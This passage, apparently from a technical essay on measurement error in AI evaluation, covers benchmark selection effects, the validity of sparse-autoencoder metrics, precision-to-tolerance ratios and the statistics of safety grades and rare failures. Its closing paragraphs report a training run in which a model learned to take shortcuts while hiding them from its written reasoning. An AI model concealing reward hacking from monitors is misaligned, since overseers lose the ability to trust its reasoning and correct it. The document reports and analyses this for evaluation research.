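Selection of this kind happens in practice. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the top score. Messing used the Arena matches described earlier to estimate how much a developer could gain by publishing only the top score from 27 equally good variants. The estimated gain was 45 Elo points with human votes and 56 with a single judge model and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

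More votes reduce only the error that comes from voters and matches. At 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the leaderboard, Messing projects a gain of 10 points with human votes, 41 with the single judge and 7 with the averaged judges. The single judge's preferences set a floor here too, which more votes can't lower.

### Very small benchmarks

Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so some researchers use a small subset of its questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how often such subsets rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. Their measure, the minimum detectable ability difference, is the smallest difference between two models' full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

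No method of selecting ten questions could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, ten questions ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, while 500 often did so more than 90% of the time. The selection methods helped with very small subsets, but separating similar models often took around 250 questions, and a random sample of that size did about as well.

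This standard is much more lenient than the usual one for power. If the errors are roughly normal, a gap of only 0.84 standard errors is enough to get the order right 80% of the time, while detecting a difference at the 5% level with 80% power takes a gap of 2.80 standard errors. A subset with a minimum detectable ability difference of 2 points by the lenient standard would therefore need a gap of nearly 7 points to meet the usual one. The lenient standard may be enough for a developer choosing between two cheap experiments, where a wrong choice does little harm.

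Even by the lenient standard, small subsets are unreliable for the comparisons researchers make most often. Yauney and colleagues found that 51% of pairs of instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were too close for a subset of 25 MMLU-Pro questions to rank reliably.

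## Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

Averaging reduces random error but not bias, so it can't improve a metric's validity, or how well it tracks the property researchers want to measure. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of an SAE's features could have low reseed noise and still separate SAEs well. As an extreme example, the number of letters in an SAE's name differs between SAEs but never changes between runs, so it would have a very large number of distinct categories (ndc).

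The gauge formulas show why. Suppose each SAE has a true quality T and its own fixed bias b. Both stay the same in every reading, so the study's estimate of σ_p includes both. If they are independent,

σ_p² = σ_T² + σ_b²

and the more the biases vary, the higher the ndc. In an invented example with σ_T = 0.01, σ_b = 0.05 and σ_g = 0.01, the ndc is 7.2, well above AIAG's minimum of 5. An ndc of 7.2 normally means that single scores put 94% of random pairs in the right order. Here, they would match the order of true quality only 56% of the time. Adding judges or datasets to the study reveals only the biases that differ between them. A bias that stays the same under every condition looks exactly like a real difference.

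### What could replace the certified block?

Nobody has a reference SAE of certified quality to test metrics against, but Chanin's audit uses three substitutes. With synthetic data, researchers can calculate an SAE's true quality. A deliberately damaged copy of an SAE must be worse than the original. Later snapshots from a training run should be better than earlier ones.

For the synthetic test, Chanin used the SynthSAEBench data, which contains 16,384 known features. Many are arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature for a dog breed, for example, can be active only when the feature for dogs is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and measured their true quality in two ways, which we'll call direction match and activation match. Direction match pairs the SAE's features with the true ones and averages how closely their directions agree. Activation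 match measures how accurately the SAE's features activate when the true ones do.

The table gives rank correlations with direction match. A value of 1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as their true quality, and −1 means the reverse order. Each SAE has room for only 4,096 features, so Chanin assumes it learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent. The remaining features serve as a control, because a better SAE should have no advantage on features it doesn't contain.

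| Metric | Features tested | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | Combinations, inside the SAE | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | Combinations, outside (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | Inside the SAE | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | Outside (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
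| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | Inside the SAE | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tend to rise with SAE quality, as they should. SCR's reliability changes with N, the number of features removed, even when nothing else does. It tracks quality fairly well at some values of N, but at N = 500 better SAEs tend to score lower, so averaging over more seeds would only make the wrong ranking more stable. TPP tracks quality at high N, but it does so even better on the control features, which suggests that its scores depend on something other than quality.

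SCR has a problem at N = 10 too. A perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in one or two features, so removing ten also removes at least eight unrelated ones.

Reconstruction error had the highest ndc of any metric on the panel of very different SAEs, at about 20, but tests on synthetic data show that a low error doesn't mean an SAE has recovered the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered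 43% of the true features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

### Scores near the ceiling

A valid metric stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that nearly everything scores close to the maximum. When Chanin tested sparse probing on single features with k = 16, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SAE quality, measured by direction match, therefore varied by 0.23, while accuracy varied by only about 0.01. If the relationship were linear, an error of 0.002 in accuracy would correspond to an error of about 0.05 in direction match, a fifth of the whole range. So a metric can have very little noise and still be too coarse to compare good SAEs.

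Scores on harder tasks correlate better with direction match. With k = 16, the correlation was 0.49 for single features but 0.87 for combinations of features. On real language models, probing scores are further from 1, but nobody knows what a perfect SAE would score there, so they may be closer to their maximum than they appear.

### How far does the synthetic evidence carry?

Even on synthetic data, "true quality" covers more than one quantity. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either direction match or activation match, so every metric has two chances to succeed. Sparse probing on single features with k = 16 correlates at +0.49 with direction match but −0.22 with activation match. A researcher who cares mainly about when features activate would judge it less favourably.

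The same setting also removes a different share of features depending on the SAE's size. At N = 500, it removes 12% of the features in a synthetic SAE with 4,096 features, but less than 1% of those in the large Gemma SAE. The correlation of −0.64 for SCR may therefore not hold at N = 500 on a real SAE.

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data. SCR's correlation with direction match at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, and Chanin argues that noise in the choice of tasks can't explain so wide a range. However, each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five items, the rank correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of the range could come from which SAEs happened to be in each set. The control for sparse probing also failed on two variants, where sparse probing's correlation on outside features rose to about 0.7, apparently because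 those features were active more often or more strongly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, how strongly they are correlated and how they form hierarchies, because nobody knows these facts about real models. They also warn of "unknown unknowns". Results on synthetic data may not transfer to real models. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, TopK had a clear advantage on synthetic data, but on a real model it was no easier to distinguish from weak baselines than the other designs were. Autointerp and RAVEL have no synthetic versions, because autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model.

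### Damaging an SAE on purpose

Chanin used damaged SAEs to test all six metrics on a real model. The first was the smaller Gemma SAE with its decoder shuffled, so each feature activated on the same text as before but added another feature's direction to the reconstruction. A second version had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. The averages below come from three runs of a reduced version of the benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores.

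| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder leaves the first three scores unchanged because those metrics use only the encoder, the part that decides which features activate. RAVEL, SCR and TPP change the model's activations through the decoder, so their scores collapse. (Chanin describes all three falls as well outside reseed noise. For TPP, the fall is only about 2.4 standard errors, which isn't significant with three runs each.)

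This is nearly the opposite of the result on synthetic data, where sparse probing did best and SCR and TPP did badly. SCR can detect a broken SAE and still rank working SAEs incorrectly.

It can be acceptable for sae-probes to ignore the decoder. Someone who wants to flag text on a dangerous topic needs a feature that activates on the right passages, and the decoder doesn't affect that. The metric becomes misleading when researchers use it to choose an SAE for editing a model's behaviour. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of validity in judge models, describes a modern view that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the instrument alone. On that view, sae-probes can be valid for detection but invalid as a measure of overall SAE quality.

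The last column shows the score an SAE can get without learning anything. On sae-probes, random weights score 0.745, so the original SAE's 0.881 is only 0.136 higher. On autointerp, the score of 0.694 is slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would get by rejecting every passage.

### SAEs that only partly learn

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score if training may change only part of it. They built three baselines:

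- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction).
- The frozen encoder keeps random activation patterns, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on several layers of two language models. The table gives averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

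| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. On an automated explanation score, the soft-frozen SAE got 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having so many features inflates probing scores, since some of the 73,728 will match a concept by chance. The same selection effect inflates the top score among ten equally good methods.

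The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with the frozen decoder on probing and with the soft-frozen decoder on editing, and no single baseline comes close on everything. Across all the models and designs in the paper, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining 19 comparisons don't establish that the baselines and trained SAEs are equally good, because tests with only three seeds have little statistical power.

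The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature it has learned, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the baseline's directions have practically no chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these metrics. That would explain why Chanin's fully random SAE did so much worse. The metrics can show whether an SAE has learned anything, but they are poor at measuring how much.

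Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each metric.

Some tests do produce large gaps. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE features to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. A probe on the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than one on random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed (95% interval −1.2 to 4.9). But the gap was larger when the study chose the single best feature for each attribute on half the trials and scored it on the other half. The SAE's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1, was then 0.18 higher than that of random directions (interval 0.14 to 0.22).

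Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested SAEs for vision models by removing a feature, recording how the model's output changed, and doing the same with the closest feature from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of trained pairs passed, but none did when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. That control is weak. By Li's formula for the error at the edited layer, a pair can meet the same standard there only if the two directions have a cosine of at least 0.87, which a random direction will almost never reach. A more informative control kept every direction and shuffled the encoder. None of these pairs passed, even though a comparison of directions would rate them as perfect matches.

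Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on random models often had explanation and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. The explanations may well be accurate, because even a random network passes on information about which word it received, but they don't describe anything a model has learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found high explanation scores on a random GPT-2, although the features did not reappear when the SAE was trained from another seed. It suggests checking for reappearance as well as explanation scores.

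Stability scores need their own baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each score with the value that random dictionaries would give. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was within 1.5% of that random value.

### Scores that fall as training continues

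On the panel of similar SAEs, TPP with N = 500 ranked the same variant best for all three training seeds, but that variant was only the one whose score fell least during training. On the panel of very different SAEs, the TPP score fell for all four SAEs, by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. The steepest fall adds up to nearly 0.09 by the end of training, more than twice the minimum reliable difference for this metric. The SCR score with N = 10, the standard setting, fell for two of the four.

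Chanin takes this as clear evidence against both metrics, since it implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. For TPP, however, the falling scores may reflect improvement. TPP scores rose during training for all four SAEs when N was 10 or less and fell for all four when N was 50 or more. If training concentrates each concept in fewer features, removing ten features becomes more precise, while removing 500 takes out more features that belong to other concepts. Even then, the falling scores would mislead anyone who assumed that higher was better.

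In the synthetic results, TPP with N = 500 had a correlation of +0.60 with direction match, while TPP with N = 10, which rises during training, had almost none. No setting of TPP both rises during training and correlates well with direction match.

The training check also assumes that SAEs keep improving as they train. But training directly rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and the synthetic experiments show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the true features. Scoring snapshots of SAEs trained on synthetic activations would test this, because researchers could calculate each snapshot's true quality.

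## Comparing measurement error with the margin a decision allows

Even a valid metric can be too imprecise for one decision and more precise than another decision needs. A gap of 0.005 in benchmark accuracy might matter to a researcher choosing between two SAEs, but not to a company that will accept any SAE scoring above 0.75. Engineers therefore compare measurement error with the tolerance, the range of values within which the decision stays the same. The precision-to-tolerance ratio is

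P/T = k · σ_g / (upper limit − lower limit)

The multiplier k is usually 6, because a band six standard deviations wide covers 99.7% of normally distributed errors. Older studies often use 5.15, which covers 99%. The usual limits are the same 10% and 30% that AIAG sets for the error share.

Unlike the number of distinct categories (ndc), P/T doesn't depend on how much the parts vary, which is why Accumold's instrument could have a P/T of less than 15% and still resolve only one category. For inspection, where each part passes or fails, AIAG recommends comparing error with the tolerance, and says the parts in such a study needn't cover the process's whole range. Similarly, a safety benchmark might be unable to rank five models and still show that all five are well inside a limit.

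### One name, several ratios

P/T values from different sources may not be comparable, because some use a multiplier of 5.15 and others use 6. Wheeler and Jones (2018), in *Honest Precision-to-Tolerance Ratios*, say AIAG switched from 5.15 to 6 around 1990, but Hoffa and Laux still used 5.15 for Accumold in 2007. With 6, their 14.65% becomes 17%. SPC for Excel's *A Tale of Two Precision to Tolerance Ratios* (2020) points out that AIAG didn't adjust its limits when it changed the multiplier. An instrument that passed at 26% under the old definition therefore fails under the new one, at just over 30%.

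The definitions differ more when there is only one limit, as there usually is for safety. Minitab's *What is %tolerance?* gives the example of a lumber mill, which has a maximum for how much a beam may warp but no minimum. Minitab halves the spread of the error and divides it by the distance from the average measurement to the limit:

P/T = 3 · σ_g / |limit − average|

If the average is past the limit, Minitab doesn't calculate a ratio. SigmaZone keeps the full 6σ_g but doubles the distance, which gives the same ratio as Minitab's method. JMP's *Gauge R&R Option* (2021) lets the user choose k and describes the one-sided tolerance as the distance from a historical mean to the limit, but doesn't mention halving the error. Taken literally, that description gives twice Minitab's ratio when both use the same mean and k is 6.

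With a single limit, P/T again depends on which parts are measured, because they determine the average. Adding a few very safe models to a study would move the average away from the limit and lower P/T without making the measurements more precise. For a decision about one system, it makes more sense to use the distance from that system's own score to the limit. AIAG's thresholds are then very strict. A P/T of 30% means the score is ten standard errors from the limit, and even a P/T of 100% means it is three standard errors away.

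### An invented limit on violations

Suppose a benchmark measures the percentage of a system's responses that violate a safety policy, and grades a system "good" if the rate is between 2% and 5%. (All figures here are invented.) The grade band is 3 percentage points wide. If the standard error of a measured rate is 0.5 points, P/T is 6 × 0.5 / 3, or 100%. Reducing P/T to 30% requires a standard error of 0.15 points.

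For a violation rate near 5%, about 1,900 independent prompts give a standard error of 0.5 points, and about 21,000 give 0.15. These figures include only the error from sampling prompts. If judges differ in leniency by more than 0.15 points, a laboratory with one judge can't reach 30% with any number of prompts.

Grades are still informative at a P/T of 100%. If the true rates are spread evenly across the band, the share of systems that wrongly get a neighbouring grade is about 0.8σ_g divided by the width of the band, or 13% of P/T. About 13% of these systems therefore get the wrong grade at a P/T of 100%, and about 4% do at a P/T of 30%.

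Most of the wrong grades go to systems near a limit. With an upper limit of 5%, a system with a true rate of 5.5% gets a measured rate below the limit about 16% of the time, and a system exactly at the limit passes half the time. The laboratory can make such passes rarer by setting the pass mark inside the limit, which leaves a guard band between the two. A guard band of 1.645 standard errors, or 0.82 points, puts the pass mark at 4.18%, and a system exactly at the limit then passes 5% of the time.

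| True violation rate | Passes with the mark at 5% | Passes with the mark at 4.18% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 4.0% | 98% | 64% |
| 4.5% | 84% | 26% |
| 5.0% | 50% | 5% |
| 5.5% | 16% | 0.4% |

The guard band also makes some acceptable systems fail. A system with a true rate of 4.5% now fails about three times in four. More precise measurement makes these failures less common. With a standard error of 0.15 points, a guard band of only 0.25 points gives the same protection, and that system passes 95% of the time.

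### Counting wrong verdicts

P/T doesn't directly measure how many verdicts will be wrong. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* cites the statisticians Woodall and Borror, who recommend examining the risk of misclassification because the usual ratios don't show how often an instrument accepts bad parts or rejects good ones.

The main guide to calculating those risks is JCGM 106, republished by OIML as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, since the buyer usually bears the cost, and the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk. Both risks depend on the items' true values as well as on the measurement error.

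In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500, and about 10% of them aren't. The factory tests each one with a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 0.04 ohms, and applies a guard band of 0.02 ohms at each end. Of every 100 resistors, 84 pass, including one bad one, and the factory throws away nine bad resistors and seven good ones. The meter's P/T is 60% (a derived figure), twice AIAG's limit, but testing with it still cuts the share of bad resistors among those shipped from about 10% to about 1%.

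In the violation-rate example, the number of wrong verdicts depends heavily on the systems' true rates. Suppose the true rates of 1,000 systems follow a normal distribution with an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 1 point. With a limit of 5% and a standard error of 0.5 points, about 34 systems pass wrongly and 61 fail wrongly. The guard band reduces the wrongful passes to about 2 but raises the wrongful failures to 280. If the average were 3 points below the limit instead of 1, only about 3 systems would get the wrong verdict, even without a guard band.

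iSixSigma's *A Comparison of Measurement System Analysis Metrics* reports the same pattern from simulations. The chance of accepting a bad part depended mostly on how close the parts were to the limits and much less on the precision of the gauge. An imprecise gauge accepted few bad parts when nearly all the parts were far from the limits, and a gauge with an acceptable P/T misclassified many when the parts clustered near them. Safety benchmarks could easily produce such clusters, because a developer whose system fails has a reason to adjust it until it just passes.

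When the true value is close to a threshold, even a fairly large sample gives unreliable verdicts. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) studied factories that approve a process if its capability index is at least 1.33. The index measures how comfortably the process's output fits within the specification. With 32 samples and a true index within about 0.05 of the threshold, more than 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

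Some standards therefore limit the risk itself. According to Keysight's *A Guard-Band Strategy for Managing False-Accept Risk*, the American calibration standard Z540.3 allows at most a 2% risk of accepting an instrument that is out of tolerance. A rule like this is easier to defend than a 30% limit on P/T, because people can discuss whether a 2% risk is acceptable. But it is harder to apply, because calculating the risk requires some idea of how the true values are distributed.

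A guard band can also go outside the limit, which makes wrongful failures rarer instead. OIML gives the example of a police radar with an error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. A regulator who has to prove a violation before withdrawing a product might also put the guard band outside the limit, while one who requires proof of safety before release would put it inside. Neither guard band protects against an unknown bias. OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it recognises, which is a strong assumption for a judge model.

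### Does P/T exaggerate the error?

Wheeler and Jones argue that P/T "overstates the damage due to measurement error". Wheeler's alternative measures how much of the tolerance a factory loses to guard bands. SPC for Excel applies both versions to a gauge with a σ_g of 5.65 and limits of 225 and 305. The standard P/T is 42%, which AIAG would call unacceptable. Wheeler's version uses a guard band of 1.35σ_g at each end, and the two bands take up about 19% of the tolerance.

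With guard bands of that size, Wheeler's ratio is always 45% of the standard one, so both rank instruments in the same order. The advantage of Wheeler's ratio is that it describes something a factory would do. SPC for Excel says that these guard bands give at least a 96% chance that an accepted part is within the limits. That seems too high for a reading at the edge of the accepted range, where a margin of 1.35σ_g gives a chance of about 91% if nothing else is known about the part. The higher figure presumably relies on an assumption about how the parts vary.

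### The smallest change that matters to patients

Medical researchers face a similar problem with questionnaires about pain or quality of life. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) distinguish the smallest change a questionnaire can detect from the smallest change that matters. The smallest detectable change is 2.77 times the standard error of measurement, the same factor used for the minimum reliable difference between two SAEs.

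Estimating the smallest important change requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, called an anchor. Researchers might ask patients whether they feel better, then average the change in score among those who report a minimally important improvement. The result depends heavily on how much improvement they count as important. It was close to one standard error of measurement in studies that counted feeling "a little" or "somewhat" better, and 2.3 or 2.6 standard errors in studies that required a larger improvement. All of these are below the 2.77 standard errors needed to distinguish a change in one patient's scores from error, so a change could matter to a patient and still be too small to detect.

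Medical researchers disagree about what to do in that case. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* says that a valid important difference should be at least as large as the detectable one. *Score interpretation thresholds for the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer*, which covers a thyroid cancer questionnaire, advises doctors to treat such a change as suggestive but unconfirmed. The second position makes more sense, because a patient's pain doesn't become less important when the questionnaire is imprecise, and raising the threshold to match the error would hide the need for a better questionnaire.

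Averaging over patients also helps, but only with claims about the group average. *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache* found that one patient's score had to improve by 15 to 21 points, depending on the part of the questionnaire, to exceed measurement error. For a group's average score, 3 to 5 points were enough. A trial can therefore show that a treatment improves scores by 6 points on average without showing which patients it helped.

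### Where could a tolerance come from?

Hardly any interpretability metric has a stated tolerance. Chanin's minimum reliable differences are the smallest differences a metric can detect, and nobody has established whether a gap of 0.008 on sae-probes matters to SAE users. The closest things to pass marks are suggestions that circuit overlap should exceed 0.8 and that the intraclass correlation of feature scores should be at least 0.5, but both concern how stable the results are, not how people will use them. AIAG tells engineers to find out how people will use the data before deciding what statistical properties a measurement needs, and no one has done this for most interpretability metrics.

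A tolerance can come from a limit on deployment. If a company decides that a monitor built on SAE features may miss at most 5% of dangerous requests, and the monitor misses 3%, the margin is 2 percentage points. This works only for metrics that measure what the limit applies to, such as the miss rate. Converting a reconstruction error or a circuit's faithfulness score into a miss rate requires a relationship that no one has measured. The limit may also have been chosen mainly because it is a round number. OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, so statistics can't determine them.

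Researchers could instead use a downstream task as an anchor. In a hypothetical example, they train twenty SAEs, build a monitor from each, and find that each 0.02 increase in the sae-probes score goes with one more percentage point of dangerous requests caught. If they would switch SAEs for a gain of 2 percentage points, the smallest important difference in score is 0.04. That is five times the minimum reliable difference of 0.008, so one run of each SAE would be precise enough.

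This seems the most practical approach for research metrics, but another task could give a quite different tolerance, just as different anchors do in medicine. de Vet and colleagues also report that the smallest important change can depend on the starting score and can differ between improvement and deterioration. A gain of 0.04 might likewise matter more at one point on the scale than at another. The relationship might also hold across twenty very different SAEs but disappear among close variants, whose scores differ mostly by noise. Someone who has the compute to run the downstream task on every new SAE also has little need for the metric.

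A tolerance can also come from the cost of a wrong choice. Suppose a researcher runs a benchmark once on each of two SAEs and picks the higher scorer. If the true gap is d, the average loss in score is

d × (chance of choosing the worse SAE)

Picking the higher-scoring SAE loses little on average, because a wrong choice is unlikely when the gap d is large and does little harm when d is small. The average loss peaks at 0.24σ_g, when d is about 1.1σ_g. For sae-probes at k = 5, σ_g is 0.002 if reseed noise is the only error, so the peak loss is about 0.0005. A researcher who needs a good SAE for one project can therefore pick the higher scorer, even if the gap is far too small to publish as a finding.

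It is hard to estimate how much is lost for each point of difference in score. In the calculation, the loss is proportional to the gap, but a wrong choice does more harm if other researchers build on the chosen design for years. In safety decisions, a small difference in score could separate a harmless failure from a very harmful one, and the people who choose the system may not be the ones harmed.

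## How fine a resolution safety comparisons need

MLCommons publishes the grade thresholds for AILuminate, its judge-scored safety benchmark, so readers can compare the benchmark's error with a tolerance used in practice. The official test has 12,000 private prompts. Most grades depend on how often a system's responses violate the safety standard relative to a reference system's.

| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
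|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says its reference combines the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons cautions that its grades are relative rather than absolute measures of safety, and that variation in models' responses makes the results significantly uncertain.

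### How precise are the grades?

If the reference's violation rate is v, the band for "Good" runs from 0.5v to 1.5v, so its width is v. With n independent prompts, a system in the middle of the band has a standard error of about √(v/n). The precision-to-tolerance ratio is then

P/T = 6·√(v/n) / v = 6 / √(n·v)

The product n·v is the number of violating responses the reference would give, so grades are imprecise when violations are few, even if the test has many prompts. MLCommons also grades each of the 12 hazard categories separately. The table uses invented rates for the reference and assumes 1,000 prompts per hazard.

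| Reference's violation rate | P/T, overall grade | P/T, one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 190% |
| 3% | 32% | 110% |
| 6% | 22% | 77% |

By AIAG's limits, all the hazard grades are unacceptable, and the overall grade is conditionally acceptable only when the reference's rate is 6%. The share of wrong grades is less alarming. If the reference's rate is 3% and the systems' true rates are spread evenly across the band, sampling error gives about 4% of the systems the wrong overall grade and about 15% the wrong grade for a given hazard.

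The limits contain error too, because MLCommons has to measure the reference. If it uses the same 12,000 prompts and finds a rate of 3%, the upper limit for "Good" has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the score of a system at that limit. A chance error in the reference score moves the limits for every system at once, so it could change many grades without changing the ranking.

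The evaluator that judges responses is another source of error. Messing notes that MLCommons replaced its ensemble of judges with a single deterministic evaluator in version 1.2. A deterministic evaluator always gives the same response the same verdict, so its errors are all bias. Relative grades remove part of that bias, because an evaluator that misses a third of all violations lowers both the system's rate and the reference's by a third, leaving their ratio unchanged. False alarms don't cancel. Suppose the true rate is 2% for the reference and 3.4% for a system, which is 1.7 times as high, so the correct grade is "Fair". If the evaluator also flags 1% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 3.0% and 4.4%, and the system gets a "Good".

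"Excellent" has an absolute limit, so it has no such protection. An evaluator that wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand would put a perfect system at the limit. Sampling error also matters more here, because 0.1% of 12,000 responses is only 12 violations. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would produce fewer than 12 violations about 46% of the time. To be 95% confident that a system's true rate is under 0.1%, MLCommons would have to find six violations or fewer.

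Developers' own safety reports are harder to analyse in this way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Each level describes what a model could enable someone to do, so evaluators must decide which test score corresponds to it before they can divide the measurement error by the model's distance from that level.

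The error bars that developers do publish may be too narrow. Messing points out that OpenAI's system cards calculate intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI warns these intervals can be "overly tight". They don't account for uncertainty from the choice of problems, so Messing advises readers to treat intervals from reruns alone as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

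### Failures too rare to see

For some failures, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, a rate of 0.1% may be far too high. A test might then find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after a clean run

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

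If a model produces no failures on 1,000 prompts, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. With 12,000 prompts, the bound is 0.025%, which still allows up to 250 failures per million such requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million prompts without a failure.

Comparing two models is harder still. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of trials per model is

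n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one model fails twice as often as another, researchers need to see roughly 70 failures, about 47 from one model and 23 from the other, to be fairly sure of detecting the difference. That takes about 4,700 trials per model if the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, and about 47,000 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Five failures against none isn't enough to show that the models differ, because when two equally good models produce five failures in total, all five come from the same model about 6% of the time.

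All of these figures assume independent trials, but test designers often write a hazardous request once and then vary its wording. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the second, so the second refusal is only partly new evidence. If prompts come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 12,000 prompts were 1,200 requests in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth about 2,200 independent prompts, and the bound after a clean run would rise from 0.025% to 0.14%. Telling 1% from 0.5% would take nearly 26,000 prompts per model instead of 4,700. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count requests instead of wordings.

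The bound also depends on how many failures the judge misses. If it misses 20% of them, the bound rises by a quarter. False alarms are easier to deal with because people can check a few dozen flagged responses by hand.

Even a very low bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech, so its estimates would be precise but incomplete. Malicious users look for requests that the test designers didn't think of, so testing more prompts of the same kind would do little to rule out failures on those requests.

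### When a crude metric is enough

Some effects are large enough to show up on almost any metric. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The worry was that the model would learn to hide its shortcuts instead of avoiding them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.

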